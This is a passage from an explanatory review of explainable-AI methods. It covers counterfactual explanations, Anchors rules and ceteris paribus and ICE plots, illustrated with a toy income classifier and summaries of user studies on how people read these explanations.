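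Some players got suggestions from DiCE and others from UFCE (User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanation), which Suffian had developed earlier with other researchers. UFCE finds the features that carry the most information about the outcome, then searches nearby for a valid row that changes at most three of them. Both methods kept to limits the player had set. A control group played without a help button.

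The researchers recruited 101 people and analysed data from 70: 24 in the control group, 26 with DiCE and 20 with UFCE. Players with DiCE scored significantly higher than the control group, and players with UFCE scored significantly higher than both other groups. After the game, both explanation groups were better than the control group at naming which plants mattered, and did not differ significantly from each other.

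So DiCE's output helped people without AI training get better results and learn which features matter. But the control group had no help, so part of the gain in scores may just reflect that the others were given workable answers. Players with DiCE also changed the two irrelevant plants more often. Unnecessary changes in DiCE's suggestions, like those in Ana's third pair, could have encouraged this, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

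UFCE's advantage over DiCE needs confirming in a larger study by other researchers. The groups were small, and the analysis excluded 10 of the 36 people who finished the game with DiCE, mostly because they failed an attention check, but only 3 of the 23 who finished it with UFCE.

The questionnaire results were less consistent than the scores. UFCE's users found its suggestions more actionable and felt safer relying on them, but the two groups that received suggestions did not differ significantly in how satisfying or useful they found them. Trust in the system was about the same in all three groups, including the one that received no help.

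### Feeling satisfied

In the drink-driving study, people trusted counterfactuals more than causal statements and were more satisfied with them, although both groups predicted the app's output equally well. Celar and Byrne found the same pattern when people rated each explanation as they read it. Warren and colleagues worry that such explanations could lead people to trust an app without understanding it any better. This could easily happen if an organisation chose its explanations by customer ratings.

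People can also rate a counterfactual highly for the wrong reason. In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) asked 135 people to judge suggestions from two methods. Wachter and colleagues' original search gave a single suggestion, while CARE gave five, kept race and gender fixed and never lowered anyone's age. The suggestions concerned students likely to fail a course for 66 participants and people in the Adult data for the other 69.

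With the students, CARE did better on every rating. On Adult, participants preferred only the number and variety of its suggestions. They did not find them significantly more realistic, more sensible or better at explaining what had to change. Spreitzer and colleagues noticed that the older method often changed only age. Its suggestions made some students younger, which is absurd, but made people in the Adult data older, which happens without any effort. Participants may have found the suggestion to become older agreeable even though it gave them nothing to do. Everyone saw CARE first, so the order may also have affected the comparison.

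People may also not recognize a single counterfactual as an explanation. In Bove's experiment, 11 of the people shown one example said they had received no explanation, compared with two in each of the other groups. Of all 109 participants, 65 were dissatisfied. Many wanted to know why a change would help, but a counterfactual doesn't include the reason. In VanNostrand and colleagues' study, 69 of 252 participants made the same complaint, especially about suggestions that seemed backwards, such as asking for a larger loan. A few suspected that the lender was predatory.

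In that study, people's sense of their own understanding was a better guide to their scores. Those who felt they understood more, or answered more confidently, tended to score higher. But the analysis combined people who were shown points with people who were shown regions, and seeing regions raised felt understanding, confidence and scores, so the link may be weaker among people who see the same format.

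### From the model to the world

People can correctly read a counterfactual as a statement about the model and still draw a false conclusion about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* with a story about Tom, a friend who wants a higher salary. In the first experiment, 93 people considered nine factors. Some could plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree. Others were more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse, or had no obvious connection to pay, such as owning an office plant.

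A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary.

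People who had read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups. They did not see the factors as stronger predictors of earnings than people who had seen only the prediction did, so the counterfactuals had affected what they thought would work. The effect was small overall and clearest for factors that nobody would normally suggest. It did not appear for the degree or the choice between private and public sector, which people already recommended highly.

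A second experiment with 271 people replicated the result and tested a remedy. Half of the participants read a note saying that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it. Those who had heard about the AI system also read that such systems learn correlations, and those who saw counterfactuals read that the explanations describe these correlations too. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the note reduced recommendations to about the level of those who had seen only the prediction.

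The warning is easy to add and probably worth including, but participants saw it again just before they answered. Tešić and Hahn did not test whether it would still work a week later, when someone is deciding what to do. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because the warning made the expected answer obvious.

The right wording depends on the model's purpose. Ana's classifier only estimates her income, so the note would be good advice. If a lender used the same classifier to decide on loans, an investment gain would change the decision even if it changed nothing else. A general warning about correlation might discourage her from taking a step that would get her the loan. She would need to know that the change would alter the lender's decision but might not raise her income.

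## How Anchors finds rules that are enough for a prediction, and how people apply them

An anchor for Ana is a rule made of facts about her that are almost always enough for the classifier to predict "at most $50,000". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented the method in *Anchors* (2018), two years after LIME, partly to fix a weakness they saw in their earlier work. A LIME chart doesn't show which other people it applies to, so readers may apply it to people it doesn't fit. With an anchor, readers can check whether a person meets the rule's conditions.

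### Precision, coverage and confidence

The *precision* of a rule is the share of perturbed rows meeting its conditions that get the same prediction as the instance. Its *coverage* is the share of all perturbed rows that meet the conditions. For a rule *A*, an instance *x* and a distribution *D* of perturbed rows *z*,

prec(*A*) = average of 1[*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)] over rows drawn from *D* that satisfy *A*

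cov(*A*) = share of rows drawn from *D* that satisfy *A*

where 1[…] is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise.

The user sets a target precision τ, usually 0.95. For an arbitrary model, the program can only estimate precision from samples, and a lucky sample can make a poor rule look good. A second setting, δ, limits this risk. The method looks for the rule that solves

maximise cov(*A*) subject to P(prec(*A*) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

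Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.05, which gives a confidence level of 95%. The separate 95% target allows up to 5% of the rows under the rule to be exceptions, while the confidence level allows a 5% chance that the rule has more exceptions than that.

For tables, Anchors creates each perturbed row by taking a whole row from a validation set and overwriting only the features named in the rule. This preserves more of the relationships between features than LIME's column-by-column sampling, but it can still create impossible people when an overwritten value conflicts with the rest of the row. Precision on a real table can therefore differ from the share of matching predictions among people who meet the rule's conditions. In Ana's population the features are independent, so the two are the same.

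### The search

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the program can't try them all. It builds rules up from nothing:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to everybody.
2. Extend each rule kept so far by one more condition that is true of the instance, in every possible way.
3. Estimate the precision of these candidates and keep the best few (ten in the 2018 paper).
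4. If any of them reach the target with enough confidence, store the one with the widest coverage.
5. Discard candidates that cover no more than the stored rule, because extra conditions can only narrow them. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates are left.

Most of the computation is in step 3. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler wants to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. A pull draws one row that satisfies the rule and runs the model on it, and it counts as a win if the result matches the model's prediction for the instance being explained.

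The program keeps a confidence interval around each rule's estimated precision. To find the best rule, it repeatedly samples from the rule with the highest estimate and from whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops when the other rule could be better by no more than a set tolerance, which is 0.1 in the paper. Choosing the best ten works in much the same way. The program uses only a few queries on bad rules and most of them on comparing rules that are close in precision. If a chosen rule's interval still contains the target precision, the program keeps sampling from that rule until the whole interval is above or below the target.

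A tolerance of 0.1 is fairly loose. The search can drop a rule in favour of one up to ten percentage points less precise, so two runs may return different anchors for the same person.

### Ana's anchor

Ana's table is so small that a search keeping ten candidates would never have to drop a single condition in the first round. Suppose instead that it keeps two, with a target of 0.95:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
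|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| No degree | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| No gain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40 hours | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Married | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| **No degree, no gain** | **1.00** | **0.63** |
| No degree, married | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| No degree, 40 hours | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| No gain, 40 hours | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| No gain, married | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The empty rule has a precision of 0.81 because 81% of the population gets the same prediction as Ana. In the first round, "no degree" and "no gain" both reach 0.90 and advance to the second round. "Married" has a lower precision than the empty rule because being married makes a prediction of "at most $50,000" less likely.

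In the second round, only "no degree, no gain" reaches the target. Every other pair covers fewer people, so the search ends. Ana's anchor is the rule "if a person has no degree and no investment gain, predict 'at most $50,000'". It applies to 63% of the population and has no exceptions, because nobody who meets both conditions can score more than 2.

Rules this broad are unusual on real data. When Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for three types of model trained on Adult, the average anchor covered between 8% and 11% of the people in the test set.

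### The same classifier with a different anchor

If only 4% of people had investment gains instead of 10%, the precision of "no degree" would rise from 0.90 to 0.96, because among people without a degree, only a gain leads to a prediction above $50,000. The rule would then pass the target on its own, and its coverage of 0.70 would be higher than the two-condition rule's new coverage of 0.67, so Ana's anchor would become "no degree".

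The precision of "no degree" depends on the population, even when Ana and the classifier stay the same. It is 0.90 in the first population, 0.96 in the second and 0.50 if all 24 possible rows are equally likely, because half of the rows without a degree include a gain. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) makes this dependence explicit by defining precision as a probability over a chosen distribution. Two branches of a bank could use the same model and give the same applicant different rules because they sampled from different customers.

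Confirming the short rule also takes many queries: roughly a thousand, by the usual formula for proportions, to show with 95% confidence that a precision of 0.96 is above 0.95. The search needs more because it uses more cautious bounds. A program with a query limit might stop before confirming the short rule and return the longer one.

One-condition anchors also occur with real models. *Nothing Else Matters*, an earlier workshop paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), explains one prediction on Adult with the rule that the model almost always predicts "at most $50,000" for people educated no further than high school. That version of Anchors searched for the shortest sufficiently precise rule rather than the one with the widest coverage. In Ana's second population, both criteria select the rule "no degree".

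### Rules without exceptions

An *exact sufficient reason* is a set of the instance's feature values that guarantees the prediction for every possible row, however rare. For an instance *x*, a set of features *S* is exactly sufficient if

for every possible row *z*: if *z* agrees with *x* on all features in *S*, then *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)

Researchers usually also require that every feature in the set be needed to guarantee the prediction. Ana has only one such reason, "no degree, no gain", and it is the same in both populations because the definition doesn't depend on how common each feature value is. "No degree" alone isn't enough, because anyone without a degree but with a gain scores at least 4.

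Sampling can't establish this kind of guarantee, because the sample may miss an exception. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) translated the model into logical constraints. A solver (a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once) then either finds a row that satisfies a rule but gets a different prediction, or proves that no such row exists.

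The same solver can find an exact reason by working in the opposite direction from Anchors. It starts with all of the instance's values and tries removing them one at a time. For Ana, it can remove her marital status and then her hours, because nobody with no degree and no gain reaches 4 points. It can't remove "no degree", because a married person with a degree and 60 hours scores 5, and it can't remove "no gain" either.

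The price is that the method needs the model's internals, so it isn't model-agnostic. Finding a minimal reason also becomes hard for large models.

### How often anchors have exceptions

Ignatiev and colleagues used the solver to check anchors for models made of boosted trees. They explained every distinct row in five datasets and counted the anchors for which at least one possible row broke the rule:

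| Data | Anchors with an exception | Average length of anchor | Average length of exact reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (re-arrest after prison) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The anchors' short length partly explains their failures. On the German credit data, guaranteeing a prediction took nine conditions on average, but the anchors had about two. On Adult, LIME's top features failed 61.3% of the time, less often than anchors, but the comparison favoured LIME because Ignatiev and colleagues used the length of an exact reason for the same row to set how many features it listed.

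However, Anchors never guarantees more than a probability. A rule with a precision of 0.99 has exceptions, so it would count as a failure here even though it does what the method is supposed to do. The 2018 experiments on real test data support this point. The average precision of anchors on unseen rows was between 95.6% and 96.2% on Adult, between 93.4% and 95.8% on the recidivism data and at least 96.7% on the loan data.

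Some of the exceptions are also rows that could never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) extracted background knowledge from the data, ruled out rows that conflicted with it, and repeated this kind of check. This removed some of the exceptions, and in one comparison the share of anchors that passed was mostly above 60%.

But an exception can be quite ordinary. For a small model that classifies animals, Anchors explained why a pit viper was a reptile with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". The toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. Counting the exceptions is a fairer test than searching for one, and Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues developed a way to count them in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations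 for Decision Trees* (2022) tested Anchors both with the data's own distribution and with all rows equally likely, and reports that it failed to give rules that were both precise and short in either setting. Its rules often included features that the tree had not used to reach the prediction.

The 2018 paper describes an anchor as a rule for which changes to the other features "do not matter", and adds "(almost)" only in the next sentence. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that if the other features really don't matter, anchors should pass the exact test. This seems unfair as a criticism of the algorithm, but it is a good warning about how people will read the output, because an "if … then" sentence sounds like a guarantee. In the second population, Ana could reasonably take "no degree" to mean that an investment gain wouldn't help her, when it would take her well past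 the threshold. Printing the precision next to the rule would at least show that exceptions exist.

### Anchors that contradict each other

If rules can have exceptions, two of them can apply to the same person and give opposite predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this possible but "unlikely", because each rule is so precise. They suggested alerting the user if it happened and perhaps raising the precision target.

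Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, repeated the 2018 set-up on the Adult, recidivism and loan data, with four types of model for each dataset. They generated an anchor for every person in the validation sets, then used a solver to check whether any two anchors with opposite predictions could apply to the same row.

All twelve combinations of model and dataset had conflicts. The share of opposing pairs that were compatible, and therefore conflicting, ranged from 3.3% to 7.9% on Adult, 0.3% to 7.8% on the recidivism data and 1.1% to 9.4% on the loan data. On Adult, the boosted trees alone had 3,195 conflicting pairs. Logistic regression had the highest share on every dataset. Siala and colleagues suggest that less accurate models lead to worse anchors, but logistic regression was about as accurate as the other models on the loan data.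 It also produced the fewest distinct rules on every dataset, so its rules may have been broader and more likely to overlap.

These percentages count pairs of rules, and the share of people covered by two conflicting rules may be much smaller. In Ana's second population, her anchor is "no degree", which predicts "at most $50,000". The anchor for somebody with an investment gain is "gain", which predicts "above $50,000" and has no exceptions. Both rules meet the target, but they give opposite predictions for the 2.8% of the population with a gain and no degree.

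Two conflicting rules can overlap only so much, because everyone covered by both must be an exception to one of them. If both rules really reach a precision of 0.95 on the same population, the overlap can't exceed 5% of the first rule's coverage plus 5% of the second's, which is 3.7% of the population here. So "unlikely" is fair for a randomly chosen person and a given pair of rules, but an organisation that gives out thousands of anchors should expect some customers to find that a neighbour's rule contradicts their own prediction.

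### Cut-offs, long rules and running time

Anchors usually divides numeric features into bins before the search, as LIME does. The Alan Turing Institute lists the resulting arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations. A poor choice of bins can leave a person without any anchor. For example, a married woman with a degree and no gain who works 20 hours scores 3, and "20 hours, no gain" is a perfect anchor for her. If the program puts 20 and 40 hours into one bin, the best available rule, "at most 40 hours, no gain", has a precision of 0.925. Adding all her other values lowers the precision, because an otherwise identical person who works 40 hours scores 4. Ribeiro and colleagues' point that a rule matching the whole instance is always valid therefore doesn't hold when a condition covers a range of values that the model scores differently.

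Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, compared five ways of choosing the bins. On Adult, quartiles worked best with all four types of model tested. The rules averaged 6.4 to 6.8 conditions, compared with about 9 when a clustering algorithm set the boundaries. Quartiles also scored 0.98 on a measure combining precision with coverage, while most of the alternatives scored 0.66. That is surprisingly high for rules with more than six conditions, unless most of the conditions exclude hardly anybody. Over all five datasets, a method that uses as few intervals as possible ranked first, so no method is best for every dataset.

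Anchors also get longer when a prediction is near the decision boundary. In the 2018 paper's example, a married blue-collar worker had a 57% predicted probability of earning more than $50,000. His anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race, sex and age range. Almost any change would have flipped the prediction, so a reader could learn little from the rule except that the case was close. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME chart may be more useful here. Ana's anchor would also get longer if she got a degree and kept her other values. Her score would be exactly 4, and her anchor would be "married, with a degree, 40 hours", which covers 5% of the population instead of 63%.

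*MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) speeds up this sampling by storing the broad, less precise rules that the search finds before it reaches an anchor. For a similar instance, the program adapts a stored rule and continues the search from there. On Adult, the average time per explanation fell from 8.5 to 4.0 seconds for a random forest and from 0.18 to 0.10 seconds for boosted trees. It fell much more, from 513 to 59 seconds, for a language model that classified film reviews.

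A search that starts from another case's rule can end with unnecessary conditions. For the language model, the average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues also report setting δ to 0.6, which by their definition requires only 40% confidence that a rule meets the target. The time savings might therefore differ under the 2018 paper's stricter setting. For a table like Adult, saving a few seconds matters mainly to organisations that must explain thousands of decisions.

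### Anchors and LIME in the hands of 26 students

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For both the Adult and recidivism datasets, each student first looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten new people. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing a second. Each student saw LIME explanations for one dataset and anchors for the other. The researchers told students to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

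In this study, precision means the share of a student's answers that were right, and coverage means the share of cases the student answered at all. Multiplying the two gives roughly the share of all cases that students got right:

| Data | Explanations seen | Precision | Coverage | Right, of all cases | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 55% | 80% | 44% | 30 |
| | One LIME | 68% | 89% | 61% | 29 |
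| | One anchor | 100% | 43% | 43% | 13 |
| | Two LIME | 90% | 79% | 71% | 38 |
| | Two anchors | 87% | 62% | 54% | 11 |
| Recidivism | None | 83% | 64% | 53% | 36 |
| | One LIME | 98% | 55% | 54% | 25 |
| | One anchor | 98% | 25% | 24% | 14 |
| | Two LIME | 73% | 63% | 46% | 24 |
| | Two anchors | 96% | 45% | 43% | 19 |

After seeing one anchor on Adult, the students answered fewer than half of the cases, but they made no mistakes and took less than half as long as with LIME. With one LIME explanation, they answered nearly all the cases and got more right overall, but they were confidently wrong on about 28% of them. Which result is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. Somebody checking a model before it makes bail decisions would probably prefer that readers abstain when they are unsure.

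Anchors' advantage in precision was less stable than the results after one explanation suggest. After two explanations on Adult, LIME was slightly ahead, while on the recidivism data the precision of LIME's readers dropped from 98% to 73%. With only about 13 students in each cell, some of these changes may be due to chance. Students using anchors were faster in all four comparisons, and 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

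The option to abstain especially favors anchors, because a narrow rule leads people to answer only the easy cases. Hase and Bansal therefore made participants answer every case in their later comparison. The students in the earlier study also knew what a model and a prediction were, so that study doesn't show whether lay users would be as careful.

### Reading "enough" as "required"

An anchor gives no information about people who don't meet its conditions. But people often say "if" when they mean "only if". A child who hears "if you finish your homework, you can go out" will rightly assume that unfinished homework means staying in. A reader who treats Ana's anchor the same way will conclude that anyone with a degree or an investment gain gets a prediction above $50,000.

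That would be wrong about half the time. The anchor covers 63% of the population, and the classifier places all of them at or below $50,000. Outside the anchor, it places 19% of the population above $50,000 and 18% at or below it. An unmarried colleague with a degree and no gain is in that 18%, since he can score at most 3. He gets the same prediction as Ana even though her anchor doesn't cover him, and his own anchor would be "unmarried, no gain".

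The correct answer for someone who doesn't meet the rule's conditions is "I don't know". Students in the 2018 study were given that option and chose it more often with anchors than with LIME. A bank's customer isn't given it and may not think of it. Adding a sentence such as "people who don't meet these conditions may get either result" would address the mistake directly, though the 2018 study did not test this.

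## How ceteris paribus plots vary one feature, and how people read them

A ceteris paribus plot shows how a model's prediction for an instance changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. The curve is the instance's *ceteris paribus profile* for that feature. It includes the feature values that leave the prediction unchanged, which a counterfactual would omit.

### Computing a profile

*Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter of an online textbook on explaining models, defines the profile of an instance *x* for feature *j* as

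*h*(*z*) = *f*(*x* with feature *j* set to *z*)

The program replaces one feature's value in the row with a series of values *z*, runs the model each time and plots the outputs. The method needs no surrogate and draws no random samples, so two runs with the same settings give the same curve. Anyone who can query the model can check any point on the curve.

For a numeric feature, the user or the software has to choose a grid of values to try. The chapter's software uses 101 evenly spaced points by default. Documentation hosted by Quantargo describes a different default, which places the points at quantiles of the data, so they lie closer together where values are common. It also describes an option to add the instance's own value, which the grid might otherwise miss.

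The grid limits how precisely a reader can locate a change. With 101 points between $0 and $100,000, neighbouring points are $1,000 apart. If the model's output jumps at a gain of $5,100, the plot will show a short, steep slope from $5,000 to $6,000, and the reader can't tell where in that range the jump occurs.

A categorical feature has no order, so the program tries every category and draws a bar for each. This works well for marital status but badly for something like a postcode, which would need thousands of bars.

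### Slopes, steps and crossings

The height of the curve is the model's output, and a dot usually marks the instance's actual value. A slope shows how much the output changes per unit of the feature, and a flat stretch means changes within it don't affect the output. Slopes for different features are hard to compare, because one may be per hour and another per dollar. In *DALEX*, Biecek (2018) drew several features in one plot by converting each horizontal axis to quantiles.

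Models built from decision trees tend to produce steps instead of smooth slopes. The textbook chapter illustrates this with Henry, a 47-year-old man travelling first class on the Titanic. A logistic regression gives a smooth curve for age, with a much higher predicted chance of survival below 20. A random forest gives a more jagged curve that rises substantially only below about 13. The two models' curves for fare slope in opposite directions, although their predictions for Henry differ only slightly. Each profile therefore describes only one model's behaviour, and another model with a similar prediction may behave differently.

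For a classifier, the plot also needs a horizontal line at the threshold. The prediction changes wherever the curve crosses that line, and a steep slope that stays on one side of it changes nothing for the person concerned. Ana's four profiles contain both cases:

| Feature | Ana's score at each value | Values that put her above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment gain | no: 2, yes: 6 | yes |
| Married | no: 0, yes: 2 | none |
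| Degree | no: 2, yes: 4 | yes |
| Weekly hours | 20: 2, 40: 2, 60: 2 | none |

Marriage changes her score as much as a degree would, but doesn't move it across the threshold. A plot of only the predicted class would be flat for both marriage and hours, so a reader couldn't tell that the classifier uses her marriage.

### Many profiles and their average

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) introduced the *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot, which draws one such curve for every instance in the data. The average of all the curves is the older *partial dependence* plot, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. The partial dependence plot describes the model's average behaviour over the population, so it is not a local explanation.

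The three kinds of plot can give very different impressions of working hours in the invented classifier:

| Curve | 20 hours | 40 hours | 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana with a degree | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Population average | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Ana could wrongly conclude from her curve, or from her LIME ranking, that the classifier ignores hours. If she had a degree, her curve would rise by a point at each step and reach the threshold at 40 hours. Even that curve wouldn't show that it reaches the threshold only because she is married.

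The score stays flat for the 70% without a degree and rises by 1 per step for the other 30%, so the average rise of 0.3 per step matches nobody in the population. Hours can also decide the outcome, even though the average stays far below 4. Moving from 20 to 40 hours flips the prediction for the 13.5% who are married and have a degree but no gain.

Averaging the predicted classes gives a different curve. The share of people predicted to be above $50,000 would be 10% if everybody worked 20 hours, and 23.5% whether everybody worked 40 or 60. This curve shows the flip but not the further rise in degree holders' scores.

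An ICE plot of the same population has eight distinct curves at different heights, four flat and four rising. Goldstein and colleagues suggest shifting all the curves to start from the same point, which makes differences in shape easier to see. Here the shift reduces the eight curves to two, one flat and one rising by 2 points in total, and makes the interaction obvious.

An average can also hide an effect almost entirely. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 rows in which a feature raised the outcome steeply for about half and lowered it just as steeply for the rest. The partial dependence curve of a model trained on these rows was almost flat, while the ICE plot showed the two opposite slopes.

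### When one curve is not enough

Ana can't discover the interaction from her four profiles, because each changes one feature and keeps the rest of her current row fixed. Varying two features together and drawing a surface or heatmap can show it. This takes many more plots, since a table with 14 features has 91 pairs, and people may find surfaces harder to read than curves.

Another remedy is to draw a separate curve for each relevant condition. Ana would then see a flat line labelled "no degree" and a rising one labelled "degree". *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a type of model, CALM, that consists entirely of such curves. In its example of hourly bike rentals, 8 am adds 246 to the predicted number on working days and subtracts 122 on days off. CALM isn't a post-hoc explanation, because an organisation would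 have to replace its existing classifier with it. Related methods draw similar curves for existing models.

How much interactions matter depends on the data. On the bike data, the typical error was about 100 rentals for a model with a single curve per feature, 62 for CALM and 39 for an unrestricted boosted-tree model. On Adult, all three had an accuracy of 87.0%. Interactions seem to add little to accuracy on Adult, so Ana's classifier may exaggerate the problem there. But a model trained on Adult can still contain interactions, and its profiles can still mislead the people they affect.

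### People who could not exist

Like LIME and DiCE, ceteris paribus plots can produce impossible rows, because they hold every other feature fixed. The Adult dataset records education twice, as a name and as a number. Changing only the name from "HS-grad" to "Doctorate" produces a row with a doctorate and a high-school education number. In the Titanic example, changing Henry's class from first class to deck crew raises the random forest's predicted chance of survival from 24.6% to 45.4%, but the altered row still has his first-class fare.

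Marks along the axis can show which values occur in the data. They help readers spot extreme values, but a value that is common in the data may still be impossible given the rest of Ana's row.

Partial dependence has the same weakness, because it averages over the impossible rows. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, describe an alternative called *accumulated local effects*. At each value of the feature, this method measures how the output responds to a small change among the instances that have that value. It then adds these responses up along the axis:

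ALE(*x*) = ∫ average of [∂*f*/∂*xⱼ* among instances with *xⱼ* = *z*] d*z*, from the lowest value up to *x*

To estimate the effect of moving from 59 to 60 hours, the method uses people who already work about that much, not people with 10-hour jobs whose hours are changed to 60. The result is still an average, so it can't replace Ana's own profile.

For a single instance, the usual remedy is to change related features together. Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou (2026) do this in *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* for the light spectra of distant planets, where neighbouring wavelengths are strongly linked and changing one alone gives a physically impossible spectrum. They can use physics to decide which wavelengths to change together, but somebody explaining an income prediction has no comparable theory of how education, occupation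 and hours vary together.

### Changing an input and changing a life

Like a counterfactual, a profile describes the model's output for a different row, not what would happen if the person changed. The textbook chapter warns about this using the example of a model that predicts the survival of lung cancer patients from their treatment. A profile for treatment shows how the prediction changes with treatment, but estimating the treatment's effect on survival requires a causal model.

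People can easily mistake a change in the model's prediction for a real-world effect. In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025), one interviewee imagined adjusting a patient's drugs and doses in a what-if tool "to see how these changes affect the patient's blood pressure". The tool can't show that unless its model was built to estimate treatment effects. The paper warns that designers must allow for linked features, such as blood pressure and heart rate.

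Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, address part of the problem by letting other features respond to the change. Their method needs a causal model of how the features affect one another, in addition to the classifier. The program sets the chosen feature to a new value, uses the causal model to update the features that depend on it, and runs the classifier on the updated row. Repeating this along the grid gives a *total dependence* curve. Holding the other features at their observed values instead gives a *direct dependence* curve, which Loftus and colleagues prove is identical to the ICE curve.

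In their example, parental income *P* affects school funding *F*, and both affect graduates' starting salary *S*. Apart from random noise,

*F* = 2*P*³ and *S* = *F* − *P*²

Suppose *P* rises from 0.5 to 1. With funding held at 0.25, the salary falls by 0.75. But the higher parental income also raises funding from 0.25 to 2, and with this included the salary rises by 1. The direct and total effects have opposite signs, so someone who used the direct curve to decide on a policy would get the direction of the effect wrong.

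Ana's degree bar shows a score of 4 because her hours stay at 40. If, in the causal model, people in her position worked 20 hours after getting a degree, the total dependence plot would show 3 instead, and if they worked 60 hours, it would show 5.

Someone has to supply this causal model, and it may be wrong. When several causal models are plausible, Loftus and colleagues draw the range of curves they produce. For Ana's degree, that range would run from 3 to 5, with the threshold in between. A range is less convenient than a single bar, but it shows that we can't tell from the classifier alone what a degree would do for her.

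The classifier can be wrong about income even when the causal model of the features is correct. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on their salary data, and the forest's direct dependence on parental income rose where the true direct effect fell. A total dependence plot can therefore help Ana predict what the classifier would output for her after a real change, but it doesn't show what she would earn.

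### What-if interfaces

An interactive version lets people change the inputs themselves and watch the output. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this with 199 people, about 70% of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. Each participant saw one of several interfaces for a model that used 15 attributes to sort university applicants into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

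Two interfaces let people adjust an applicant's attributes, and two only let them browse fixed applicants. One interface in each pair also had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. Participants then answered 12 questions, such as what would happen if one attribute rose from 40 to 70 and the others stayed the same. The researchers hid the names of three attributes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already believed about admissions.

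| Interface | Correct answers (out of 12) | Extra minutes compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | – |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Fixed applicants and bar chart | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Adjustable applicant | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Adjustable applicant and bar chart | 7.5 | 7.1 |

People who could adjust the inputs gave about two more correct answers than people who saw fixed applicants, and the bar chart added about one. Neither benefit depended on education or technical knowledge. People with adjustable inputs also felt they understood the model better, but no interface changed how much people trusted it. Those with adjustable inputs spent nearly five minutes longer than those with fixed applicants, so some of their benefit may have come from the extra time rather than the controls.

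Cheng and colleagues explained a linear model, in which raising an attribute has the same effect on every applicant's underlying score, so people can learn the direction of each attribute's effect by changing it once. In Ana's classifier, changing the hours would have no effect until she also changed the degree. She could discover this with an interactive tool, but not from a printed curve of her hours. However, the study gives no evidence that people would think to try changing both.

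When adjusting a feature doesn't change the result, users may also be unsure whether the tool registered the adjustment. This happened to a participant when Cheng and colleagues tried out early designs, so the team added a loading animation and made the tool refresh the decision after every adjustment, even if the decision stayed the same. Ana would need similar feedback when she moves her hours from 40 to 60, or she might mistake the unchanged result for a fault.

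*Outcome-Explorer* (2021) combined a what-if interface with a diagram of how the features affected one another. The diagram can show people which features have no path to the outcome before they try changing them. The model was itself causal, so the diagram showed how it worked. For an ordinary classifier, somebody would have to draw the diagram from outside knowledge, and an incorrect one could lead people to change the wrong features.

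### Evidence on reading the curves

The textbook chapter describes ceteris paribus plots as easy to understand, but few researchers have tested them directly with lay users. Cheng and colleagues' participants changed inputs and saw a decision, so their results don't show whether people can read a curve. Most of the other evidence comes from related plots or from people with technical experience.

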